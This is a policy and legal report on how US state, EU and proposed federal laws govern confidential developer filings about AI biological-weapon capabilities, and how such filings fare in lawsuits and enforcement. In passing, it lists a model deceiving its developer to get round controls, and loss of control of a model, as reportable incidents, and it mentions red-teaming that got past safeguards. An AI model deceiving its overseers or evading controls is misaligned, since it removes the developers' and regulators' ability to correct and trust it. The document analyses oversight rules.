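# Candor and legal risk in confidential reports on AI biological capabilities

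## What must AI developers tell governments about biological capabilities?

Several governments now require companies that train the most capable AI models to report on whether those models could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Some of what the companies file is public, and the rest goes confidentially to a government office, partly because publishing details about dangerous capabilities is itself dangerous, and partly in the hope that companies will be more candid with officials than with the public. The European Union's requirements took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's take effect in January 2027, and a federal bill is pending in the US Congress.

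Developers may not be fully open even in confidential reports. These reports describe the hazards of a company's own product, and a regulator or an injured person may later want to use them against the company. How much that worries a developer depends on what it must file, who reads the filing, and what kind of confidentiality protects it.

### What a finding looks like

A biological capability finding is a test result or judgment about how much an AI model could help someone make or use a biological weapon. The cheapest way for a developer to get one is to give the model a few hundred questions on topics such as growing a virus or working out why an experiment failed, then compare its score with that of specialists. A high score shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but not whether a person given its answers could do the laboratory work.

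In expert red-teaming, biologists spend hours or days trying to get the model to help them plan something dangerous, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. They then write an opinion on how good the help was, and these opinions vary from expert to expert.

A laboratory uplift trial comes closest to measuring what governments care about. Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other available sources. Researchers randomly assign novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the model, then give both groups the same harmless stand-in task. Suppose each group has 60 people, and 12 finish in the internet group against 21 in the model group. Success rises from 20% to 35%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. But with groups that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly minus 1 to plus 31 points. A company could truthfully report either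 that it found no statistically significant uplift or that novices with the model succeeded three-quarters more often than novices without it. Much of the trouble with candor is that true statements about the same result can give such different impressions of the risk.

Developers have good reasons to withhold the details. A full account would identify the steps at which the model helped most and the prompts that got past its safeguards, which an attacker could use almost as instructions. It would also show competitors how the company tests its models and what its unreleased models can do. Governments accept much of this reasoning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, contains a formal finding that risk reports may include information that, if made public, could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

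### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from a court

A confidential filing is a report that a government body receives and must keep from the public. In the United States, this confidentiality usually comes from an exemption to a public-records law, such as the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government documents. A developer can also withhold information through redaction, publishing a document with passages blacked out.

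An exemption of this kind determines whether a member of the public can get the report by requesting it from the agency, but it does not by itself determine whether the developer must hand the report over in a lawsuit. During discovery, the stage when each side can compel the other to produce relevant documents, a plaintiff can request the developer's copy. The developer may then claim a privilege, a legal right to withhold certain communications from a court, such as those with a lawyer. Showing a protected document to an outsider can waive the privilege, meaning the developer loses that right, and a government agency may count as an outsider.

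Besides confidentiality, lawmakers can add a use protection, a rule that nobody may obtain the report or use it as evidence against the party that filed it. This differs from a liability shield, which frees a company from paying for some harms, whatever the evidence. "Safe harbor" is a loose term for any legal protection granted on stated conditions, and it covers both. A developer with confidentiality but no use protection has a reason to file a report that technically meets the reporting duty but says as little as possible that could be used against the developer.

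### California

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties related to biology apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The act's reporting duties cover "catastrophic risk" rather than biology as such. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The California Legislature excluded risks from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form somewhere other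 than an AI model of this general type, so the definition in effect depends on uplift, though the act does not use that word. A model that recites a virology textbook creates no catastrophic risk under the act, but one that coaches a novice through a step the textbooks skip might. The developer makes the initial judgment about whether its model creates such a risk.

Suppose a large developer learns in February, from a trial like the one above, that its unreleased model substantially helps novices. Its staff are already using the model for their own research.

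Every large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it sets risk thresholds and tests against them. The framework covers methods, so the finding does not appear in the company's version. Results come later, in a transparency report that the developer must publish before or at the moment of release. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The act does not require it to send the full text to the state, so officials have no routine way to read the redacted passages.

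Between February and the release, the finding belongs in a confidential filing. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

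This channel is weaker than it sounds. The duty covers a summary of any assessment, but the act doesn't define how long a summary must be or what it must contain. The office must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but the act contains no matching instruction for internal-use summaries. The annual public digest that the office must produce from 2027 also covers only incidents. No one therefore has a duty to distinguish a careful, alarming summary from a bland one.

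The finding is also not a "critical safety incident", the category with urgent deadlines (15 days in general, 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent). The act recognizes four such incidents:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
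- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A test result showing that a model could help build a weapon is none of these. If someone used the model and people died, the deaths would count as an incident, but the February result still would not.

The confidential channel was a late compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists how the bill had narrowed since the committee first passed it. Developers would no longer have to publish internal-use risk assessments, and would instead send confidential summaries to the emergency office. The bill also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual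 harm. The committee says all the changes were meant to address opposition concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it.

There are two reasons on record for the secrecy: political accommodation and the act's public-safety finding. California's constitution requires such a finding whenever a statute limits access to government records, so the act would have included one whatever its sponsors privately thought. The finding does not mention candor. Lawmakers may have believed that confidentiality would produce franker reports, but they did not give this as a reason, and the act has few provisions for checking whether it does.

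### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 rewrote it to follow California's model closely. The amended act applies from January 1, 2027, and as of early December 2026 no developer has had to file anything under it.

From that date, large developers will deal with a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. The amended act largely adopts California's scheme: a published framework, a public report at release that may be redacted, and periodic summaries of internal-use assessments. The clearest difference is that developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline doesn't affect findings about biological capabilities, because neither state treats a test result as a safety incident.

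### The European Union

European law covers more models than California's and requires more documentation. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

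Article 55 does not itself require developers to hand over capability findings routinely. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as one accepted way of showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code. Meta refused, and companies that do not sign must show by other means that they meet Article 55. Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

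A signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market, though the code allows a short delay in some cases. The report must explain how the company tested the model, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and must include samples of the model's test outputs. Officials can compare the company's description with these samples, which makes a minimal filing harder to write than in California. The company must also update the report if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. In the February example, a result that arrived after release and undermined the justification would require a new filing, even though nobody had been hurt.

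The code provides for publishing summaries of these reports, with sensitive material removed, where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Article 78 governs everything else. It obliges the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, and in particular to protect trade secrets and public and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 leaves authorities free to exchange information with one another and to issue warnings. It does not bar the Commission from using a company's report to enforce the act against that company.

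The main account of a released model is therefore confidential in the EU but public in California, where the confidential filing concerns internal use.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

No federal statute yet requires developers to report biological capability findings. Instead, individual companies have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department. The first two, from August 2024, gave the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release.

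Under voluntary testing agreements, government staff can run their own tests, so the government may discover a capability first and then tell the company. No statute sets a form, deadline or minimum content for these disclosures, and a company can leave its agreement. Secrecy depends on the terms of each agreement and on general federal law. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a criminal statute forbids federal employees to leak trade secrets.

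The center's own legal status and funding are not secure. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte also sponsors the main federal reporting bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The bill borrows much of its vocabulary from California's act, including nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. In a change that directly affects biology, the bill refers to assistance "that is not publicly available" where California's act refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. A model whose help fell short of expert level could therefore meet the federal test if that help was not publicly available.

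The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the filings. It defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

A capability finding could reach the government by several routes. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would publish a report at release covering its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It could redact the report on much the same grounds as in California, and also to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", but it would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which would close the gap in SB 53. A developer that first supplied a model to customers under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could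 delay publication, provided the Under Secretary received the report on time.

Large developers would also have a confidential channel for reports on catastrophic risk from any of their models. The bill sets a timetable for only one kind of report, a summary of assessments of risk from internal use, due at least every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule the company proposes, whereas in California the company only has to give notice. The Under Secretary would also have to review each report submitted. Incident reports would be due within 72 hours. The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, counting theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, but a test result still would not count.

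The bill would also require very large developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization, which would have access to unredacted records and to staff and would assess their safeguards at least every six months. The organization would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. If the organization concluded from "emergent model capabilities" that its earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplement. This supplement requirement is the closest any of the American texts comes to a duty that a capability finding alone can trigger, and it falls on the assessor rather than the developer.

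The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives expressly exempts the independent assessments and their supporting materials from FOIA, but it has no such clause for the confidential reports and quarterly summaries that developers write themselves. The Under Secretary must limit those to staff who need them and guard them against unauthorized access, but if someone filed a FOIA request, the government would have to rely on the general exemptions. The omission may be a drafting oversight. It is odd because the candor of these less protected documents depends most on the developer.

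State attorneys general could opt in to receive the same confidential reports, and those who did could sue the developer for violating the reporting rules. The bill leaves open how each state's public records law would apply to the copies. It would also bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. This provision appears aimed at statutes like California's and New York's, though the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing duties would survive.

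Congress has made little progress on any of this. The bill draws on a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

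In early September, the legislative tracker LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the introduced version as its latest text (*US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

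## Can a confidential report be used in a lawsuit?

In the United States, a court can usually order an AI developer to hand over its copy of a report it filed confidentially with a government office. The confidentiality rules in California's SB 53 apply to the officials who receive the reports. They don't stop a person injured in an attack, or an investor who lost money, from demanding the same document from the developer. SB 53 does not provide the different kind of legal protection a developer would need to keep the report out of a lawsuit altogether.

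### Four protections that people call confidentiality

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption | Anyone getting the report by filing a records request with the agency | A demand to the developer for its own copy, or a subpoena to the agency |
| Duty of secrecy on officials | Officials leaking the report or sharing it with colleagues who don't need it | A demand to the developer, and often a court order to the agency |
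| Privilege | A court compelling disclosure of certain communications, such as legal advice | The facts behind the communication, and the communication itself if the developer waives the privilege |
| Use protection | Anyone obtaining the report for a lawsuit or using it as evidence against the party that filed it | Proof of the same facts from test logs, witnesses and other records, unless the statute covers those too |

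SB 53 provides the first two of these for internal-use summaries. The enacted text, *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), creates no privilege or use protection, and under its closing provisions the new duties do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. New York's amended act also exempts incident reports and internal-use risk reports from the state's public-records law, according to a guide from the insurance-industry publisher IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

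A document that is exempt from every records request can still be ordinary evidence in a lawsuit, because the exemption does not by itself make it privileged. The two protections are easy to confuse because courts link them in one direction. The Department of Justice quotes a Supreme Court ruling, *Weber Aircraft*, against using the Freedom of Information Act to get material that is normally privileged in a lawsuit.

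The leading case on a company's own copy of a confidential report is the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's acquisitions, and its demands included the company's file copies of reports to the Census Bureau. The bureau had printed "Confidential" on the forms, with a statement that nobody could use them for taxation, investigation or regulation. President Hoover had told businesses in a 1929 proclamation that they need not fear disclosure. Even the Solicitor General, who represented the government, concluded on balance that the company should not have to produce the copies.

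The Court ordered the company to produce them anyway. The secrecy section of the Census Act applied only to officials, and the justices would not interpret a statute as suppressing evidence unless its wording, read strictly, required it. They noted that Congress had said so explicitly when it wanted to keep similar reports out of legal proceedings.

Congress overturned the ruling the following year (Anderson and Seltzer 2005). The amended section, *13 U.S.C. § 9* (OpenJurist), makes the copies that businesses keep "immune from legal process" and bars their use as evidence in any proceeding without the business's consent. Some proposals for AI reporting would add a comparable full use protection. Because *St. Regis* concerned a demand from a federal agency, a court could decide that its reasoning doesn't apply to a private lawsuit over AI. But much like the Census Act in 1961, SB 53 requires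 officials to keep reports secret and has no rule about the company's own file.

### How a plaintiff gets the report

Suppose someone uses a model to carry out a biological attack, and the victims' families sue the developer in a US federal court. Their complaint must set out a plausible claim, or the judge will dismiss the case, often before discovery has properly begun. The families will not have seen the confidential report at this stage, but they will have good reason to think it exists, because the law requires large developers to file such reports on a schedule.

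If the case goes ahead, the families' lawyers send the company a written request for documents, such as every assessment of the model's biological capabilities and every report about them to any government. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitle the lawyers to anything unprivileged that is relevant to a claim or defense, as long as the burden of producing it is proportionate to the stakes. The document doesn't have to be admissible at trial. A report on whether a model helps people make weapons is plainly relevant to a suit over a weapon that someone made with its help, and with many deaths at issue, an objection to the burden of producing it would probably fail. The request covers any document the company possesses or controls, even if an agency also has a copy.

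The company normally has 30 days to respond. If it withholds a document as privileged, it must identify it and give enough detail for the other side to challenge the claim. The judge may read the document privately before ruling. The families' lawyers can also question under oath the biologists and engineers who ran the tests, and privilege doesn't cover what those people observed.

Getting the report by subpoenaing the agency is harder. Federal departments generally forbid their staff to produce records for other people's lawsuits without permission, and a plaintiff who is refused may have to bring a separate challenge. California gives public bodies a privilege to withhold information they acquired in confidence when the need for secrecy outweighs the need for the evidence. Only the agency can claim this privilege, but it could try to claim it for the developer's copy as well. In an extreme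 case, the federal government could intervene and assert the state-secrets privilege over details whose disclosure would endanger national security.

Judges usually protect hazardous details and trade secrets with a protective order, which limits who may see a document and for what purpose. The families' side can still use the report under such an order, but the judge might let only named lawyers and experts read it, on a computer with no internet connection.

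A report becomes harder to keep secret as the case approaches trial. American law presumes that the public may see the evidence on which courts decide cases, and a company that wants to seal a record at that stage must usually show compelling reasons. A judge would probably seal a laboratory protocol that could endanger the public. It would be harder to seal a sentence recording that managers knew of the danger in March, because it contains no hazardous technical detail and legal exposure alone is not normally a good enough reason.

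European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to a defendant's files. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive narrows the difference by allowing courts to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the plaintiff has presented a plausible case. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

### Losing a privilege by showing a document to the government

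Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and it doesn't protect a report that a company writes for a government office, because the company meant an outsider to read it. A harder case is a privileged document that the company later shows to the government, such as a candid legal memo attached to its filing.

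In 1978 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, let a company keep its privilege in a similar situation. Diversified Industries hired a law firm to investigate allegations of bribery, then gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. When another company sued Diversified and asked for the report, the court held in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* that Diversified had given up the privilege only with respect to the commission. Lawyers call this selective waiver. The judges feared that a stricter rule would discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

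Nine other federal appeals courts later considered selective waiver, and all nine rejected it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, joined them in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (O'Scannlain, 2012). The case was part of a long fight over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and producer in business with the heirs of the character's creators, had asked federal prosecutors to investigate a former employee for taking documents. At Toberoff's request, the prosecutors subpoenaed the documents and promised in a letter not to give them to private parties unless the law or a court required it. Toberoff handed them over. DC Comics, which was suing Toberoff and the heirs, then demanded the same documents, and the Ninth Circuit refused to block the order to produce them.

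O'Scannlain reasoned that attorney-client privilege exists to encourage candor between clients and their lawyers. Extending it to encourage candor toward the government would in effect create a new privilege, which Congress had declined to do broadly. The prosecutors' letter did not preserve the privilege, because a promise made after the lawyer gave the advice could not have encouraged frank conversation at the time. The subpoena did not make the disclosure involuntary, because nobody had threatened Toberoff with contempt of court for ignoring it.

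Federal courts apply state privilege law to state-law claims such as negligence, so *Pacific Pictures* would not govern most injury suits. But a California appeals court also rejected selective waiver in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004).

If a statute compels a developer to hand over a privileged document, the developer might keep the privilege. But SB 53 requires only a summary of a risk assessment, so a company that attaches its lawyers' memo to be helpful has disclosed it voluntarily and can lose the privilege. Waiver law in effect penalizes companies for being more candid than the statute requires.

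Companies have also asked courts to recognize a "self-critical analysis" privilege for honest internal reviews of their own failings. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), where a federal trial judge in Washington shielded the minutes of a hospital's staff reviews of patient care. Other courts have limited the privilege or refused to recognize it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that even if the privilege exists, it does not cover routine safety reviews conducted before an accident, partly because companies have good reasons to do them anyway. A red-team exercise before a model's release looks much like such a review. California's state courts are even less receptive, because state law leaves it to the legislature to create privileges.

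### What the report would prove

To win in negligence, the families must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. This is difficult after a biological attack because a criminal chose to commit it, and courts often don't hold a defendant responsible for a third party's crime unless the defendant could have foreseen it. If the developer's own report lists novices making weapons as a risk of its model, the developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such a crime.

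The report may also help a plaintiff show causation. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, a policy agency in the Commerce Department, notes that records produced for AI accountability can help injured people understand causal connections. A clear positive result in an uplift trial makes it more credible that a particular attacker needed the model, though it cannot prove it.

To decide whether a company took reasonable care, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan describes a developer facing a possible catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of the catastrophe, while an advanced program costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance. The extra $40 million would prevent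 an expected $1 billion of harm. Ramakrishnan uses these numbers to make a point about insolvency. But if they appeared in a real company's risk assessment, and the company had chosen the basic program, the plaintiffs could take their argument about reasonable care almost word for word from the company's files.

A failure-to-warn claim depends even more directly on knowledge. The plaintiff argues that the developer knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell the people who needed to know. Warning the attacker would have been pointless, so the families would have to name someone else the developer should have warned, perhaps the businesses that built services on the model or public health authorities. The confidential report helps both sides because it proves that the developer knew of the danger and that it warned a government office. Product liability, under which plaintiffs often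 bring such claims, may not cover harm from a model that a company uses only internally. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does cover such harm. This matters in California because the confidential summaries there concern internal use.

A developer that knew of a highly significant risk before release might well also owe punitive damages, according to Ramakrishnan. These are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a plaintiff seeking them from a corporation must show by clear and convincing evidence that an officer, director or managing agent was at fault. An engineer's test log may not prove that, but a government filing is more likely to have passed through senior management, so it can show which executives knew of the risk and when.

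Plaintiffs already look for evidence of this kind. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after alleged encouragement from ChatGPT, has accused OpenAI of compressing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Ramakrishnan lists several other complaints against the company with similar allegations. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that companies avoid writing down the harms of their AI systems because a court may order them to produce the records. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other suits pending. McGregor bases the argument on experience founding and running the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, and consulting with researchers and governments, but doesn't measure how much companies have left unwritten.

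Under federal securities law, investors can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly misleads them about something important to its value. Suppose a developer's public report describes biological risk as low, while its confidential filing from the same month describes its model as giving novices substantial help. If the share price fell when the truth came out, investors could sue even if no attack had taken place. But Congress requires the complaint in these suits to give specific facts suggesting fraud, and discovery normally waits until a judge has found the complaint adequate. Without a leak or a whistleblower, investors might never learn enough about the confidential filing to obtain it.

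### When a frank report helps the developer

A company accused of carelessness needs records to show that it was careful. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security, involving judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that good governance records can significantly reduce a company's exposure. Ramakrishnan also expects following best practice in testing and safeguards to give a developer some protection in a negligence suit.

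Experts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* disagreed about whether incident reporting raises a company's legal risk. The policy analyst Adam Thierer said that it could lead to litigation. An expert at the Future Society, a nonprofit, replied in effect that it lowers the risk, because a company that learns from reported incidents and makes improvements has documented its diligence.

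How a confidential report affects a lawsuit depends largely on what the company does after writing it. If the company delays the release, adds a safeguard and records a new test in which novices no longer get past the difficult step, the original finding can help show that it took reasonable care. The same finding becomes evidence of indifference if the company releases the model on schedule with no changes. The developer often can't tell which will happen when it writes the report, since the safeguard may not work or may cost more than management will accept.

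Matching the rest of the industry is only a partial defense. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case over a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A developer whose safeguards were as weak as its competitors' could lose on similar reasoning, particularly if it had described better ones in its own report.

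Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use safety measures that a defendant adopted after an injury to prove negligence. The rule doesn't protect a report filed before the attack that caused the injury.

### Following one finding through the files

Suppose a red team at a large California developer finds on March 2 that a new model helps novices complete a step in weapon-making at which they usually fail. Staff already use the model for research. The company releases it in May with a filter that a determined user can get around, and in November an attacker gets around it. The victims' families sue in California.

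The red team's test log records the prompts, the model's answers and how far each novice got. The company made it in the ordinary course of research, so it isn't privileged, and emailing a copy to the legal department would not change that. A court could order the company to produce it. Because the log might help an attacker, the judge would probably let only a few lawyers and experts see it and keep it sealed at trial.

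On March 5 the lead biologist sends the head of safety a memo that gives the result in two plain sentences and recommends holding the model back until a better filter is ready. The families could get this memo too, and it would probably damage the company more than the log would. Jurors can understand it without an expert, and a judge would seal little of it. It also proves that a manager knew about the danger and a possible precaution two months before release. Copying in a lawyer would not turn the biologist's scientific recommendation into legal advice.

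The company's lawyer then drafts the quarterly summary for California's Office of Emergency Services, with notes in the margin on whether the finding counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The notes are legal advice, so a court would probably let the company withhold them as privileged. The company is less likely to be able to withhold the draft itself, especially any passage that reappears in the final filing. It could lose the privilege by sending the annotated draft to the state, or by arguing at trial that it had relied on the lawyer's advice. It would also lose the privilege if it had used the lawyer's help to commit a fraud, such as preparing a filing it knew to be false. Some companies try to extend the privilege to the log and the memo by having lawyers direct an investigation from the start.

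The final summary goes to the state on March 31. The Office of Emergency Services could refuse a journalist's request for it and might resist a subpoena from the families, but the company would probably have to produce its own copy. A use protection like the one in the Census Act would shield that copy, but the log and the memo would still be available unless it covered them too.

The summary's effect in court depends on its wording. If it repeats the biologist's plain account, it may prove that senior managers knew of the danger, though the memo already proves much of this. If it mentions only "some assistance with certain tasks", the families' lawyers will compare it with the memo and argue that the company hid what it knew. A vague summary therefore gives a company with candid internal records little protection in a lawsuit, and could make matters worse. It would protect the company much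 better if the log and the memo were also vague, or if nobody had run the test.

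## What penalties and restrictions can follow from a report?

Officials who receive a confidential report can also act on it themselves. The developer may face a fine or, in the US federal system, a criminal charge if a statement in the report is wrong. Officials may also treat an accurate but alarming statement as grounds for restricting the model. To reduce both risks, a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to write less and keep it general.

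### Rules against false and misleading statements

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. These rules apply beyond official filings, so they cover a blog post or a podcast interview as well as the summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services. The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless mistake could still break the law.

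Fines depend on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a fine, and only large developers are liable. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum and no good-faith exception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists both changes among the concessions to the bill's opponents. For a company just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

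| Law or bill | Statements covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in any setting | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements by large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request from the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
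| Federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Materially false statements to the federal government, and schemes to conceal material facts | Usually five years in prison, plus a fine |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | Knowingly inaccurate statements and false impressions in model release reports | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

The amended act also cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of those in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. European fines can be much larger. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $600 million, and the Commission need only show negligence. Article 101 also penalizes incomplete answers to the Commission's formal requests, so a company can't protect itself by leaving damaging information out of those answers. But a company submits its Safety and Security Model Report under the voluntary code, so to punish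 a misleading report, the Commission would probably have to send the company a formal follow-up question or prove a breach of the underlying duties.

The federal false-statements law, Section 1001, applies to almost anything a person tells a federal agency, even voluntarily and without an oath. It would cover what a company tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a testing agreement, though not normally a filing with California. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and acted willfully. They would also have difficulty prosecuting a statement that was misleading but true, because the Supreme Court held in *Thompson v. United States* (2025) that a similar law, on false statements to lenders, doesn't cover such statements. Section 1001 also prohibits concealing a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally treat silence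 as concealment only if the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would hold developers to a stricter standard when they describe a biological finding to the public than when they describe it to the government in confidence. Its clause on false statements applies to the report a developer issues when it releases a model, but not to the confidential reports on catastrophic risk or the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A lie in one of those would still be a crime under section 1001, because it would go to a federal department, but a true sentence that misled officials might break no rule. However, very large developers would owe up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in the reports they send the government after each independent assessment.

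### Do these penalties encourage silence?

In the uplift trial discussed earlier, 12 of 60 novices succeeded with the internet alone and 21 of 60 with the model's help. A truthful report of "no statistically significant uplift" would be hard to prosecute under section 1001, but California could call it misleading because the best estimate is a substantial improvement. A report that gave all the numbers and explained the uncertainty would be the most informative, but it would also contain the most claims that could turn out to be wrong. The developer could also write that the model offers "some assistance with certain laboratory tasks", which would be true of almost any result. A rule that punishes only inaccuracy makes this vague statement the safest of the three.

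People argued over this problem online after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. A critic of the false-statement rule wrote that any remark about catastrophic risk now risked a penalty, so companies would do better to avoid the subject. The critic thought the effect would be worst where a company's honest view went against prevailing opinion. A defender of the act agreed that the rule would do harm by itself, but said that SB 53 also requires companies to make statements about catastrophic risk. The defender argued that if those statements have to be detailed enough, a penalty for bad-faith falsehoods does more good than harm. The critic answered that interviews and blog posts are voluntary, so the rule would still discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk in them.

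The critic is right about voluntary statements. California can't fine a company for declining an interview, and the good-faith exception can at most make speaking less risky. The defender has the better argument about compulsory reports, but only where the law requires detail, and the defender admitted being unsure how California would apply the act. A large developer that fails to send a required summary faces the same maximum penalty, $1 million, as one that sends a misleading summary. The developer can avoid both penalties by sending a vague summary, because the act sets no minimum content. The EU's code comes closer to requiring the detail that the defender's argument depends on, since companies that sign it must include samples of their test outputs.

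Neither side offered evidence of how companies had behaved. California's fines are small, so its rule may have little effect on its own, in either direction. If a company were found to have misled the public about biological weapons, publicity and later lawsuits would probably hurt it more than the fine.

California may also have trouble detecting a misleading summary. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and employee reports to other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention summaries of internal-use risk. The Attorney General might first hear of a problem from someone inside the company. The act protects employees responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the law. A biologist who wrote a blunt memo and then saw the company send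 the state a toned-down version would be well placed to report it.

### When an accurate report reveals a violation

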